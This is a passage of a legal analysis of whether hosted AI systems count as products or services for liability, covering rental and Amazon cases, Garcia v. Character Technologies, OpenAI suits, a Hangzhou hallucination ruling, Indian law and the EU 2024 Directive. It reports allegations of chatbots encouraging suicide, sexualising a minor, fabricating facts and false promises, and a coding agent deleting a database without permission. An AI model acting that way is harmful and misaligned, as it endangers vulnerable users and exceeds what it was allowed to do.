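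The closest older parallel to hosted AI is probably equipment that customers use only on the owner's premises. In *Wilson v. Dover Skating Center, Ltd* (1989), a Delaware Superior Court case, Joseph Wilson paid to enter a roller rink and paid again to rent skates. He fell and alleged that a wheel had locked. The rink argued that the skates were incidental to its business of running a rink, and warned that strict liability would spread to bowling alleys, miniature golf courses and beach clubs. The judge allowed the strict liability claim to proceed because the rink was in the best position to inspect the skates and needed them to attract customers who had none of their own.

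The judge in *Wilson* discussed decisions from other courts that had gone the other way. In *Katz v. Slade* (1970), the Missouri Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability when a golf cart's brakes failed on a municipal course. It thought the arrangement "more closely resembles a license than a lease", and compared the golfer to someone buying a merry-go-round ticket. An Illinois court took a similar view of a supermarket's shopping cart. Even in New Jersey, where *Cintrone* was decided, an appeal court declined to impose strict liability for a bowling ball that the alley had supplied without a separate fee.

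Several of these decisions depended on whether the equipment was incidental to something else. By that test, a chatbot subscription should be an easy case, because the subscriber pays for the model itself. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours on a supermarket's website seems more incidental, like the shopping cart.

### Amazon and the return of title

The Amazon cases concerned merchants who stored their goods in Amazon's warehouses and kept title until a customer bought them. Amazon displayed the goods on its website, took the payment, and packed and shipped the order.

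In *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2019), a man had bought a headlamp on Amazon from a merchant called Dream Light and given it to friends. Its batteries apparently set fire to their house, causing more than $300,000 of damage. Their insurer paid and sued Amazon. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Maryland law, held that liability for defective products falls on owners who transfer title to a purchaser for a price. Amazon was not liable as a seller because it had never owned the headlamp. The court considered Amazon's services no more relevant than those of UPS, which had delivered the parcel.

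Judge Diana Gribbon Motz agreed with the result under existing Maryland law, but she doubted the law would stay that way. "Nearly the only thing Amazon did not do was hold title," she wrote, and she thought this was "surely no accident". Courts had developed the rule when each company in a supply chain usually took title in turn, so an injured customer could nearly always find an American seller to sue. Amazon's model removes the middlemen, and the merchant may be abroad with no American address.

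In *McMillan v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2021), a 19-month-old girl had opened a remote control and swallowed its battery, which permanently damaged her oesophagus. Her father had bought the remote on Amazon from "USA Shopping 7693", an account that Amazon traced to a person in China, who never appeared in court. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Amazon counted as a seller. The Texas court decided that it did not, because in an ordinary sale only those who gave up title to the product somewhere along the chain of distribution can be sellers. Four days later, the Fifth Circuit applied that answer and reversed the trial court's decision against Amazon.

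The same Texas opinion is consistent with the rental cases, however. The Supreme Court of Texas accepted that companies which "retain title to but share the use of defective products", such as lessors, can be sellers. It described the rule that a defendant need not transfer title as "limited to non-sale commercial transactions". That rule did not apply to Amazon, because a third party had sold the product.

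The California Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020). Angela Bolger had paid $12.30 for a replacement laptop battery, and Amazon kept $4.87 of that. She alleged that the battery exploded some months later, and she spent two weeks in hospital with burns. The merchant, a Hong Kong company trading as "E-Life", did not defend the case. Amazon argued that E-Life had held title throughout and that Amazon only provided services.

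The court held that Amazon would be strictly liable if the battery proved defective. It relied on *Price* and on a 1968 case about a tyre dealer, *Barth v. B.F. Goodrich Tire Co.*, which held that a dealer could be strictly liable without selling the goods or passing on title. Amazon had put itself between the merchant and the customer, could press merchants to improve safety, and might be the only company a customer could reach. Another California Court of Appeal decision, *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC*, followed *Bolger*.

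The title test is easier to apply. The Texas majority worried that a looser definition might turn every mail carrier into a seller, although The Texas Lawbook reported that Justice Boyd, in dissent, would have treated Amazon as a seller on the ordinary meaning of the statute. As Judge Motz pointed out, however, a company can avoid liability under the title test by arranging its contracts so that it never takes title. The Californian test is less predictable, but it fits the purposes of strict liability better.

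Amazon had neither made nor owned the goods, so the Amazon decisions should not be read as a general exemption for companies that don't transfer title. A provider that develops and runs its own AI system has made and owned it, and its customers don't buy the system from anyone else. Under the Texas approach, the provider looks more like a lessor than like Amazon, if the system is a product at all. The definition in *Erie* is a bigger obstacle for claimants because, taken literally, it excludes anyone who doesn't transfer title for a price, even a rental company like Hertz. But the judges were deciding a case about a sale and did not consider rentals.

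A test based on control could produce yet another result. The Texas judges noted that the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had ruled for Amazon under Tennessee law because Amazon had not exercised enough control over a defective hoverboard. A provider of hosted AI could not easily make that argument about a system it runs and updates.

### Is using hosted AI like renting a truck?

At least in the states that follow the rental cases, a supplier cannot avoid liability merely because it kept title. Many of the reasons behind those cases also apply to hosted AI. There was no evidence that Contract Packers employed any mechanics, and users of a hosted system cannot repair it either. The New Jersey court quoted an earlier decision about a broken wire strap, in which the judges observed that only the supplier knew how its equipment had been used and could schedule tests or retire it.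 Similarly, a provider of hosted AI can collect reports of failures from all its users and decides when to withdraw a version.

The analogy is weaker on possession, because a hosted system stays on the provider's servers. Contract Packers kept the trucks in its yard, and even Wilson wore the skates. The New Jersey judges wrote about a party "acquiring possession", and the Delaware judges about the party who placed a vehicle "in circulation". A cautious court could follow the golf cart case and treat a subscription as permission to use the provider's facilities.

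Lack of possession would be a poor reason to deny strict liability, because a user without possession is even less able to check for defects. The user also encounters the danger without the provider's supervision, just as the brakes failed miles from the Hertz garage. Nobody at the AI provider normally checks each answer before the user acts on it.

Who directs the product's use is a harder question. The user of a hosted system has less control than someone who rents and drives a truck, but more than someone riding a merry-go-round, because the user chooses the task and the system carries it out. In *Cintrone*, the court could separate a driver's mistake from a mechanical failure, at least in principle. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about a painkiller dose and doesn't mention her kidney disease. If the answer harms her, a court could blame her omission or the system's failure to ask an obvious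 question. The provider also influences how the system handles careless questions, which makes it harder to treat the user's mistake as a separate cause.

A defect in hosted AI would also be difficult to prove. Cintrone offered no evidence of what was wrong with the brakes. The court still thought a jury could infer a defect, because the brakes had worked all morning and then failed completely, and a foreman had testified that he repaired them about a week later. A wrong answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence of a defect, just as it is of carelessness. The New Jersey court could define the warranty as a promise that the vehicle "will not fail mechanically during the rental period", but for hosted AI, a court would have to decide how much safety the provider had promised, and for which uses.

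These courts extended an existing rule about products to companies that supply products without selling them. None had to decide whether a truck, a ladder or a roller skate was a product. A provider of hosted AI can still argue that it supplied a service rather than a product, even if a court rejects its argument that liability requires a transfer of title.

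## Have courts treated hosted AI systems as products or as services?

Courts have done both. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated a companion chatbot as a product, but only for some claims. By the end of that year, a court in Hangzhou, China, had classed a general-purpose chatbot as a service. Much of the American case law concerns social media and ride-hailing apps rather than AI, and the trial judges in those cases disagree with one another.

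### What turns on the label

In the United States, strict liability is available only if a court treats the AI system as a product rather than a service. *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog article by Morgan Mitruka of the California Constitution Center, quotes a note in the Restatement (Third) that courts are "unanimous" in refusing to treat commercial services as products. Someone harmed by a service has to prove negligence.

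The usual justification for treating services differently from factory goods is that a provider shapes a service to the customer and deals with that customer directly, so any carelessness should be easier to trace. A hosted chatbot fits this description only in part, because the user has a contract with the provider, but nobody at the company adapts the system to that user, and millions of other people rely on the same model.

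Whether a court treats an AI system as a product or a service also affects what the trial focuses on. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green explain that in a product case, the court examines the system itself, including what its makers trained it to optimise and which safeguards they left out. In a service case, the court looks at how the people behind the system acted, often by the standards of a profession. The claimant must then also establish that the company owed a duty of care, which defendants frequently dispute.

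Treating an AI system as a product can also expose more companies to liability. A company that supplies a defective component of a product may be strictly liable for injuries the component causes, and in the Florida chatbot case the court let a claim against Google proceed on this basis.

A claimant who fails to show that an AI system is a product can still sue for negligence, which applies to both products and services. Design claims look similar either way, so the label probably matters most when a company took reasonable care and its system was still unsafe, or when the claimant cannot find out how much care it took.

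### The test for intangible things

Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", which covers a toaster but not, on its face, a chatbot. Other items, such as electricity and real property, also count as products when their distribution and use are sufficiently analogous to those of tangible goods.

A California appeal court treated electricity as a product in *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric Co.* (1985). The comparison with hosted AI is quite close, because an electricity company supplies the same thing to every household through a network, and customers use it as it arrives without receiving an object. Section 19 does not require the customer to acquire title. A provider of hosted AI could still object that electricity is uniform, whereas a chatbot gives different answers to different people.

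This kind of comparison is harder to make in states that define a product as something tangible. Berbari and Laws point out in *From Code to Courtroom* that Tennessee's product liability statute covers "any tangible object or goods produced", and that Ohio's definition also requires tangible property. An injured person in either state would have to persuade a court that software is tangible or bring another kind of claim.

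For decades, courts routinely dismissed product liability claims about software and websites. Some cases concerned entertainment that had allegedly inspired violence. In *James v. Meow Media*, the claimants blamed video games, films and internet material for a school shooting, and the courts held that ideas and images are not products. Judges in these cases distinguished the physical container from its contents, so a game cartridge could be a defective product if it caught fire, but not because the story on it was disturbing.

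That distinction still allowed for claims about software. In *Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), a California appeal court let a plaintiff proceed on the theory that a computer program itself was defective, rather than the information it produced. Later courts drew much the same distinction in cases about social media and then AI.

### Two courts, one set of social media claims

In 2023, a state court in Los Angeles and a federal court in California each considered whether social media platforms are products. The two groups of lawsuits were very similar, and accused Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat of designing platforms that addicted children.

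The state judge ruled first, in October 2023, and dismissed the product liability claims. According to Mitruka, the judge held that platforms are services because they can't be touched. The judge also did not think either of California's tests for defective design would work, because users' experiences varied so much. The judge compared applying product law to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole" and considered the flexible rules of negligence "better suited" to the new technology.

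A month later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) assessed the alleged defects one at a time instead of classifying each platform as a whole. The companies had argued that their platforms were simply services. The judge asked whether each function resembled something in tangible goods. Berbari and Laws list age verification, limits on screen time and obstacles to deleting an account among the functions she examined. She found that several could plausibly count as products. Parental controls, for instance, have long existed in physical consumer goods.

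This function-by-function approach lets a court consider a dangerous design without treating every post on a platform as a defective part. One weakness is that a person uses an app as a whole, and an injury may come from several functions working together, only some of which count as products. The approach also gives lawyers an incentive to describe a complaint about content as a complaint about a function.

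Mitruka answers the state judge's point about variation by separating the platform from its output. Each user sees a different feed, but the same software selects it, just as a hammer is the same whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The analogy is somewhat weak for AI, because a hammer's user decides where it strikes, while a chatbot's software helps determine its replies. It works better for the parts of a chatbot that are the same for every user, such as an age check or a rule for responding when a user mentions suicide.

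Other courts have been similarly divided. A California judge called Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" but did not consider its recommendation algorithms separately. In *Neville v. Snap*, parents blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of children who had bought fentanyl from other users. The judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims before hearing evidence. Two California state judges thought the Uber app mainly provided transport, while a federal judge applying California law held that it was a product.

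In *Doe v. Lyft, Inc.* (2024), a federal court in Kansas adopted a test close to the function-by-function one. A passenger alleged that a driver and an accomplice had sexually assaulted her, and that Lyft's app had approved the driver even though his photograph did not match his licence. The judge let her product claim proceed because the harm allegedly came from the app's system for checking drivers.

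### What the jury decided in K.G.M.

In March 2026 a jury in the Los Angeles litigation found against Meta and YouTube in *K.G.M. v. Meta*. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman, said that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had addicted her and damaged her mental health. The companies planned to appeal.

The jury decided a negligence claim. The judge had already removed the strict liability claims in a 2023 ruling, and Mitruka reports that they never reached the jury. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, also describe the verdict as a finding of negligence. Some commentators have instead described it as a product liability decision. Epstein Becker Green's lawyers wrote that the jury had applied "product liability logic" to the design of algorithms.

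The confusion is understandable, because the negligence claim was about the same design features that a product liability claim would have covered. The result is evidence that a company can lose in court even after a judge has classified its platform as a service, but not that a platform, let alone a chatbot, is a product.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most detailed American ruling on a chatbot is the *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies, founded by two former Google engineers, runs Character A.I., an app where users talk to characters played by a large language model, including fictional people and supposed therapists. The app is free, with a premium version for $9.99 a month. It was available through app stores and in a web browser.

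Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. According to her complaint, he began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He became attached to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, some of which held romantic or sexual conversations with him. He grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last conversation with one of the characters.

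Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google for strict product liability, negligence and several other wrongs. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a legal claim.

The defendants' broadest defence relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech that its users had a right to receive, so none of Garcia's claims could proceed, whether the app was a product or a service. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the app to video games and social media, which do receive protection, without showing how it resembled them in the relevant ways.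 She drew on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI model.

Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, so the defendants could raise the point again later. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls this analysis cursory in its page on *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

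The defendants also argued that Character A.I. was a service. Garcia replied that an app can have features of both a service and a product, and that the law need not treat it as entirely one or the other. Florida follows section 402A of the earlier Restatement, which gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. Judge Conway therefore looked at the purposes of strict liability and at other courts' decisions. One was *Brookes v. Lyft Inc.*, in which a Florida trial judge held that Lyft's app was a product. A Lyft driver had struck the claimant, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for any idea it expressed.

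She found both kinds of allegation in Garcia's complaint. Some concerned content, such as the characters' sexual messages and their remarks about suicide. Others concerned design:

- the app did not confirm users' ages
- it lacked ways to report problems
- users could not exclude indecent material
- the characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering and appearing to type.

Judge Conway held that Character A.I. was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged design defects. She dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let almost all her other claims proceed.

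Her ruling also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and supplied the specialised computing the app depended on. If so, Google could be liable as a component manufacturer. *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (Law360, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

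### How far the ruling goes

The distinction between an app and the ideas within it works well for a missing age check, but less well for the rest of a chatbot's behaviour. An author writes a book's ideas and a printer makes the object, whereas a chatbot's model produces both the words and the manner of delivering them. For example, making a character say "uhm" to sound nervous is a design choice, but that choice consists of what the character says.

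If courts applied the limit strictly, it would exclude many ordinary injuries. The woman whose skin app wrongly told her not to worry, for example, was harmed by information. Under *Garcia*, her lawyers would do better to argue that the design was defective, perhaps because the app did not ask for a second photograph or recommend a doctor when its result was uncertain. A loose reading would exclude almost nothing, because a lawyer can trace nearly every bad answer to some decision about training or safeguards. Judge Conway seemed to lean towards the loose reading when she remarked that the conversations were possible only because of the design.

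The ruling has limited authority because other judges don't have to follow a trial judge's decision, and this one concerned untested allegations. McWaters and Stubblefield report that in July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app was defective, and the case produced no final decision on whether the chatbot's output was speech.

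Lawyers still cite *Garcia* widely because few other rulings address the question for a chatbot. The ruling is reasonable evidence that an American judge may let a well-drafted design claim proceed, but much weaker evidence about whether such a claim would succeed.

### The cases against OpenAI

The next rulings may come from lawsuits over ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued its developer, OpenAI, in San Francisco in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This claim concerns a missing safeguard, so it falls on the side of the *Garcia* distinction that favours claimants.

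In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. If the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the negligence claims can continue.

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California authorised the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The claimants say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves. The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases and carries the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

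Coordination puts similar lawsuits before one judge for efficiency, and judges do not decide a disputed point of law by naming a case. McWaters and Stubblefield therefore seem to read too much into the title of the coordinated cases when they take it as a sign that courts are willing to embrace product liability for AI. The Los Angeles judge who held that social media platforms are services was also presiding over coordinated cases. So far, no court appears to have ruled in *Raine* or the other coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product.

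OpenAI has directly contested the product label in Florida. In April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and one other person at Florida State University. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI in federal court for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and that it either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was not properly designed to recognise the threat.

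Brown (2026) argues in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously reveal a plan to kill. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites the shooting among other harms.

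In September 2026 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It said it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack. In October it asked for three suits to be dismissed. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued that a chatbot is not liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT cannot be a product, "much less a defective one".

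Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi has responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI in the case. The court appears not to have ruled on the October request by early December.

If the judge follows *Garcia*, much may depend on which part of Joshi's complaint they consider central. The facts that ChatGPT supplied look like information, which courts have long refused to call a product. Its alleged failure to detect danger and stop responding looks more like a missing safety device. Whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product or a service, Joshi would still have to show that a safer design would have detected this gunman among the many people who ask about firearms for ordinary reasons.

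### A claimant who prefers "service"

Claimants don't always argue that a hosted AI system is a product. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green describe a suit that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026. Someone had used ChatGPT to conduct litigation without a lawyer, and Nippon Life alleges that the chatbot thereby interfered with a contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence. Nippon Life notes in its complaint that ChatGPT could pass the bar examination with a score of 297 but that no state has admitted it to practise.

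Nippon Life's choice makes sense because the harm it alleges seems to be financial. Strict product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so calling ChatGPT a product would not help the insurer much. By presenting ChatGPT as a provider of legal services, Nippon Life can argue for the higher standard of care that professionals owe. The case was still at an early stage when Epstein Becker Green's lawyers wrote about it in April 2026, and the complaint shows only how one company has framed its claim.

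American courts may eventually get more guidance from the American Law Institute. Berbari and Laws report that it began a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, to work out how existing common-law rules apply to harm from AI. Congress could settle the matter sooner by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would define AI systems as products.

### The Hangzhou hallucination case

The Hangzhou Internet Court gave a firmer answer than any of the American judges. It dismissed a claim over information that a chatbot had invented (a "hallucination"). The court has not published the judgment. The fullest account in English is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), which lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons based on the court's December 2025 summary.

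A man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions. It described a nonexistent campus of a real university and maintained the claim when he challenged it. After he produced evidence, the chatbot told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the chatbot's operator there for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot's offer was a binding promise.

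The court first held that the chatbot's promise was not binding. Under Chinese law, only people and organisations can make a legally binding declaration, and an AI system is neither. The company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer of its own, so the chatbot was not its agent, representative or messenger. The judges also thought Liang could not reasonably have relied on the promise, because the output of generative AI is so uncertain.

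The judges then had to choose between strict product liability and ordinary fault, and they chose fault, classing the chatbot as a service. One reason was that China's rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, refer to "generative artificial intelligence services". Another was that generative AI lacks the standardised, stable and inspectable measures of quality that the judges associated with products. They also feared that strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

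Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds two more reasons. The judges did not consider generated content a high-risk activity in general, and they thought developers have limited control over a chatbot's answers.

After deciding that liability depended on fault, the court examined what care the company owed. A provider has a strict duty to review for toxic or illegal content. It must also take effective steps to reduce merely inaccurate content, but need not guarantee that every answer is right. The judges thought current technology could not check every answer to every possible question.

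The company also had to tell users prominently about the chatbot's limits. When a question concerned someone's safety or property, the company had to give a conspicuous warning at the right moment. The court found the notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen where people typed sufficient.

Finally, the company had to use the technical measures that were standard in its industry. It had completed the required national security filings and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court would expect more of a provider in healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship. Because this chatbot mostly helped people write and look things up, the court applied the ordinary standard and found that the company had met it.

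Liang had also suffered no actual harm, since the false campus had not affected any decision he made. The court dismissed his whole claim, and neither side appealed. He would probably have lost under strict product liability as well, because it also requires damage. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers note that the case leaves open what a provider owes when a hallucination causes serious harm, especially to a child or another vulnerable person.

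The result differs less from *Garcia* than the labels "product" and "service" suggest. A Chinese court following this reasoning would apply its heightened duty to a companion app like Character A.I. and ask about warnings and safeguards, much as an American court would in a design case. The difference would be clearest if the provider had taken every standard precaution and a child had still come to harm. The provider would probably win in Hangzhou, but it might still lose a strict liability claim in Florida if the jury thought the design was defective.

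The court's point about inspectable quality is the least convincing part of its reasoning. In *Escola*, Justice Traynor thought customers' inability to check a product was a reason to make the manufacturer strictly liable, while the Hangzhou judges treated a related difficulty as a reason not to. Their position makes some sense, since a court needs a standard of quality before it can identify a defect. But if nobody can say how reliable a chatbot should be, it is equally hard to say what a careful company would have achieved.

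### India's law covers both

India's legislature has made the distinction between products and services much less important. Under the Consumer Protection Act 2019, product liability covers both defective products and deficient services, and a consumer can claim against manufacturers, sellers and service providers. A service is deficient if it has a fault or imperfection, and deficiency also includes negligence that causes loss or injury. In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) argue that the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a coding agent that deletes a database without permission.

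The Act replaces the American distinction between products and services with one between paid and free services, because its definition of a service excludes anything supplied free of charge. A paying subscriber to a chatbot might be able to claim while a free user could not, even if the same model gave them the same dangerous answer. Sewell Setzer used both versions of Character A.I. at different times. A lawyer could try to avoid the exclusion by arguing that the free version is a product, and a court would then have to decide whether the software is a product or a service.

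The Act also limits harm to injury, illness, death and damage to other property, along with the distress that accompanies them, and excludes commercial or economic loss. Kumar and colleagues know of no consumer case about AI in the Indian courts, so their reading remains untested. They suggest that low public awareness and a lack of technical capacity in enforcement may explain the absence of cases. The European Union's 2024 Directive, by contrast, classes software as a product however the company supplies it.

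### Did the missing transfer of ownership matter?

None of the reported reasons for these rulings is that the user did not own the system. The Los Angeles judge relied on intangibility and on the variety of users' experiences. The Hangzhou judges relied on the wording of the Chinese rules, the instability of AI output and the burden on industry. A company that sold its chatbot on a memory stick could have made nearly the same arguments, because a downloaded model can also produce false information, such as a description of a campus that does not exist.

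In *Garcia*, Judge Conway came closest to the subject of ownership when she cited a Florida Supreme Court decision extending strict liability to companies that lease out goods. Lessors keep title, so the citation, if anything, suggests that strict liability can apply even when ownership does not pass to the customer. She cited the decision as an example of how Florida courts extend the rule to new situations by looking at its purpose.

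The judge in Garcia's case also did not distinguish between the app on a user's phone and the model on the company's servers. A future defendant might try to, by conceding that the downloaded app is a product but insisting that everything on the servers is a service. The result would be odd, because most of the features Garcia complained about, including the imitation of human habits, depend on the hosted part and would therefore be treated as a service.

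Courts gave control more weight than ownership, but drew different conclusions from it. The Florida defendants denied owing Sewell a duty of care. Garcia conceded that they had no physical custody of him or control over him, and relied instead on the company's control over the app. Judge Conway replied that Garcia had cited no authority for this argument, and pointed to a case in which a hospital's duty rested on its ability to supervise and restrain a confined patient. The judge did find a duty for a different reason, because the defendants had released the app to the public and were "in a position to control" the risk it created. The Hangzhou judges, by contrast, considered a provider's limited control over its chatbot's answers a reason not to hold the provider strictly liable.

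Both courts may have described the facts correctly, since a provider can control its system without foreseeing every answer. Strict liability has never required a manufacturer to foresee the particular failure that injures someone, so the Hangzhou court's point about foreseeability is a stronger objection to finding a provider negligent than to calling its system a product.

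## How does the EU's 2024 Directive treat software that is never sold?

The 2024 Directive covers software whether or not anyone sells it or hands over a copy. A provider of hosted AI therefore can't avoid the EU's product liability rules by keeping the system on its own servers, though it might avoid them by showing that it performed a service and only used software to do so. The EU's legislators did not define the difference between supplying software and using it to perform a service, and the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it.

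### Supply instead of sale

Article 4(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines a product as any movable item, expressly including electricity, raw materials and software. The Directive does not define software, which the European Law Institute describes as a conscious choice by the drafters. The Institute says its earlier proposals influenced the text, so it knows the law well, but its reading does not bind courts.

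The Directive deals with hosted systems in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that introduce an EU law and explain its purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals are not themselves binding. In recital 13, the European Parliament and Council list operating systems, applications and AI systems as examples of software, and state that software is a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage". This includes software stored on a device, accessed through a network or the cloud, or supplied as software-as-a-service, where the supplier runs the program and the customer uses it online. A hosted chatbot fits the last description closely. Under the same recital, the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

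The product must also have reached the market. The 1985 Directive, which the new one replaces, used the phrase "put into circulation" without defining it. The new Directive has two more precise terms. One is *placing on the market*, which means first making a product available in the EU by supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity. Opening a chatbot to the European public seems to be enough. Customers don't have to pay, so the Directive covers a free chatbot as fully as a paid one, unlike India's consumer law.

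A company *puts a product into service* when it first uses the product commercially in the EU without having first placed it on the market. The recitals mention lifts, machinery and medical devices as possible examples. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, so a company that builds an AI system and never gives customers access to it may still be liable as the manufacturer.

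Neither term depends on title, delivery or possession. The Directive's definitions mention ownership only once, in connection with "fulfilment service providers", which offer at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching without owning the goods. Such a company can be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there. By contrast, Amazon escaped liability in several American cases because it had never held title to the goods it stored and shipped.

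### Digital services that belong to a product

Recital 17 excludes "services as such" from the Directive, except for *related services*. A related service is a digital service so closely connected to a product that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The recital's examples include a service that supplies traffic data to a navigation system, one that regulates a smart fridge's temperature, and a voice assistant that controls other devices.

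A related service counts as a component of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control, meaning that the manufacturer supplies it or consents to another company supplying it. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands is not enough to count as consent. Internet access is not a related service because manufacturers don't control it, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses its internet connection may itself be defective.

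For components, a court does not need to distinguish software from services. Suppose a toy maker builds a hosted AI model into a talking robot. If the robot tells a child to do something dangerous, the toy maker can't defend itself by arguing that the conversation was a service. That argument is more plausible for a company that offers the same model on a web page, without a toy.

The Directive covers software as a service but not a genuine service, a distinction that matters when a hosted system stands alone. In both cases, a company may run software on its own computers for a customer. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity rules for digital products, defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. This definition doesn't help much in telling the two apart, since an online tax adviser and an online tax program both depend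 on code.

### Driving one's own car or taking a taxi

The European Law Institute would ask whether the provider offers software as a tool for others to use or uses it to deliver a service. A tax adviser who uses a calculator to work out a client's bill provides a service, and so does a lawyer who uses generative AI to draft part of a brief. For less obvious cases, the table shows how the Institute's four criteria apply to its comparison of a driver with a taxi passenger and to some of its digital examples.

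| Criterion | The customer is the user | The company is the user |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose this software over other means? | A driver takes their own car | A taxi company picks the car |
| Who decides when and how often it runs? | A driver sets off at any hour; a bank runs a credit-scoring system day or night | A passenger waits for a free taxi; a bank depends on a scoring company's service hours |
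| Who supplies the prompts or data? | A driver turns the wheel; a bank enters its customers' data | A taxi driver turns the wheel; a scoring company filters the bank's data and enters it |
| Who first checks the result? | A driver sees that they have arrived; a traveller judges a navigation app's route | A taxi driver checks the destination; a railway employee checks the train connection |

In the Institute's easiest illustration, a lonely person turns to a companion chatbot for advice. The chatbot strongly suggests suicide as a solution to their problems, and they are severely injured in an attempt. The injured person chose the chatbot, decided when to talk to it, typed the messages and was the first to read the replies. The Institute considers the chatbot clearly a product. If courts agree, a family bringing a case like *Garcia* in Europe would not have to argue that a chatbot resembles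 a toaster or an electricity supply.

In the hospital illustration, the answer depends on who is sued. The hospital chose the diagnostic AI that missed the patient's cancer, so the system is a product in a claim against the AI company. In a claim against the hospital, interpreting the system's output is a service, and the patient's family would have to rely on national law, usually by proving negligence. In *Dutrueux* (2011), the Court of Justice similarly held that the Directive then in force did not make a hospital liable as the manufacturer of another company's defective heated mattress, which the hospital had used during surgery.

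The outcome in the hospital example could change if the hospital instead sent its tissue samples to an outside laboratory, whose staff ran the same AI and checked each result before reporting it. By the Institute's criteria, the laboratory would then be the user and would provide a service. If the laboratory had also developed the AI, the patient would lose their easiest claim under the Directive, even though the model, the mistake and the injury would be the same.

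In the harder illustration, on content moderation, a social media company's AI decides which posts people see and in what order. It leaves only negative posts in one person's feed, and that person becomes depressed and attempts suicide. The company chose the software and decides how it runs, and the person only scrolls through the feed. The Institute thinks the moderation "may be considered a service" because it is integral to a broader set of platform functions.

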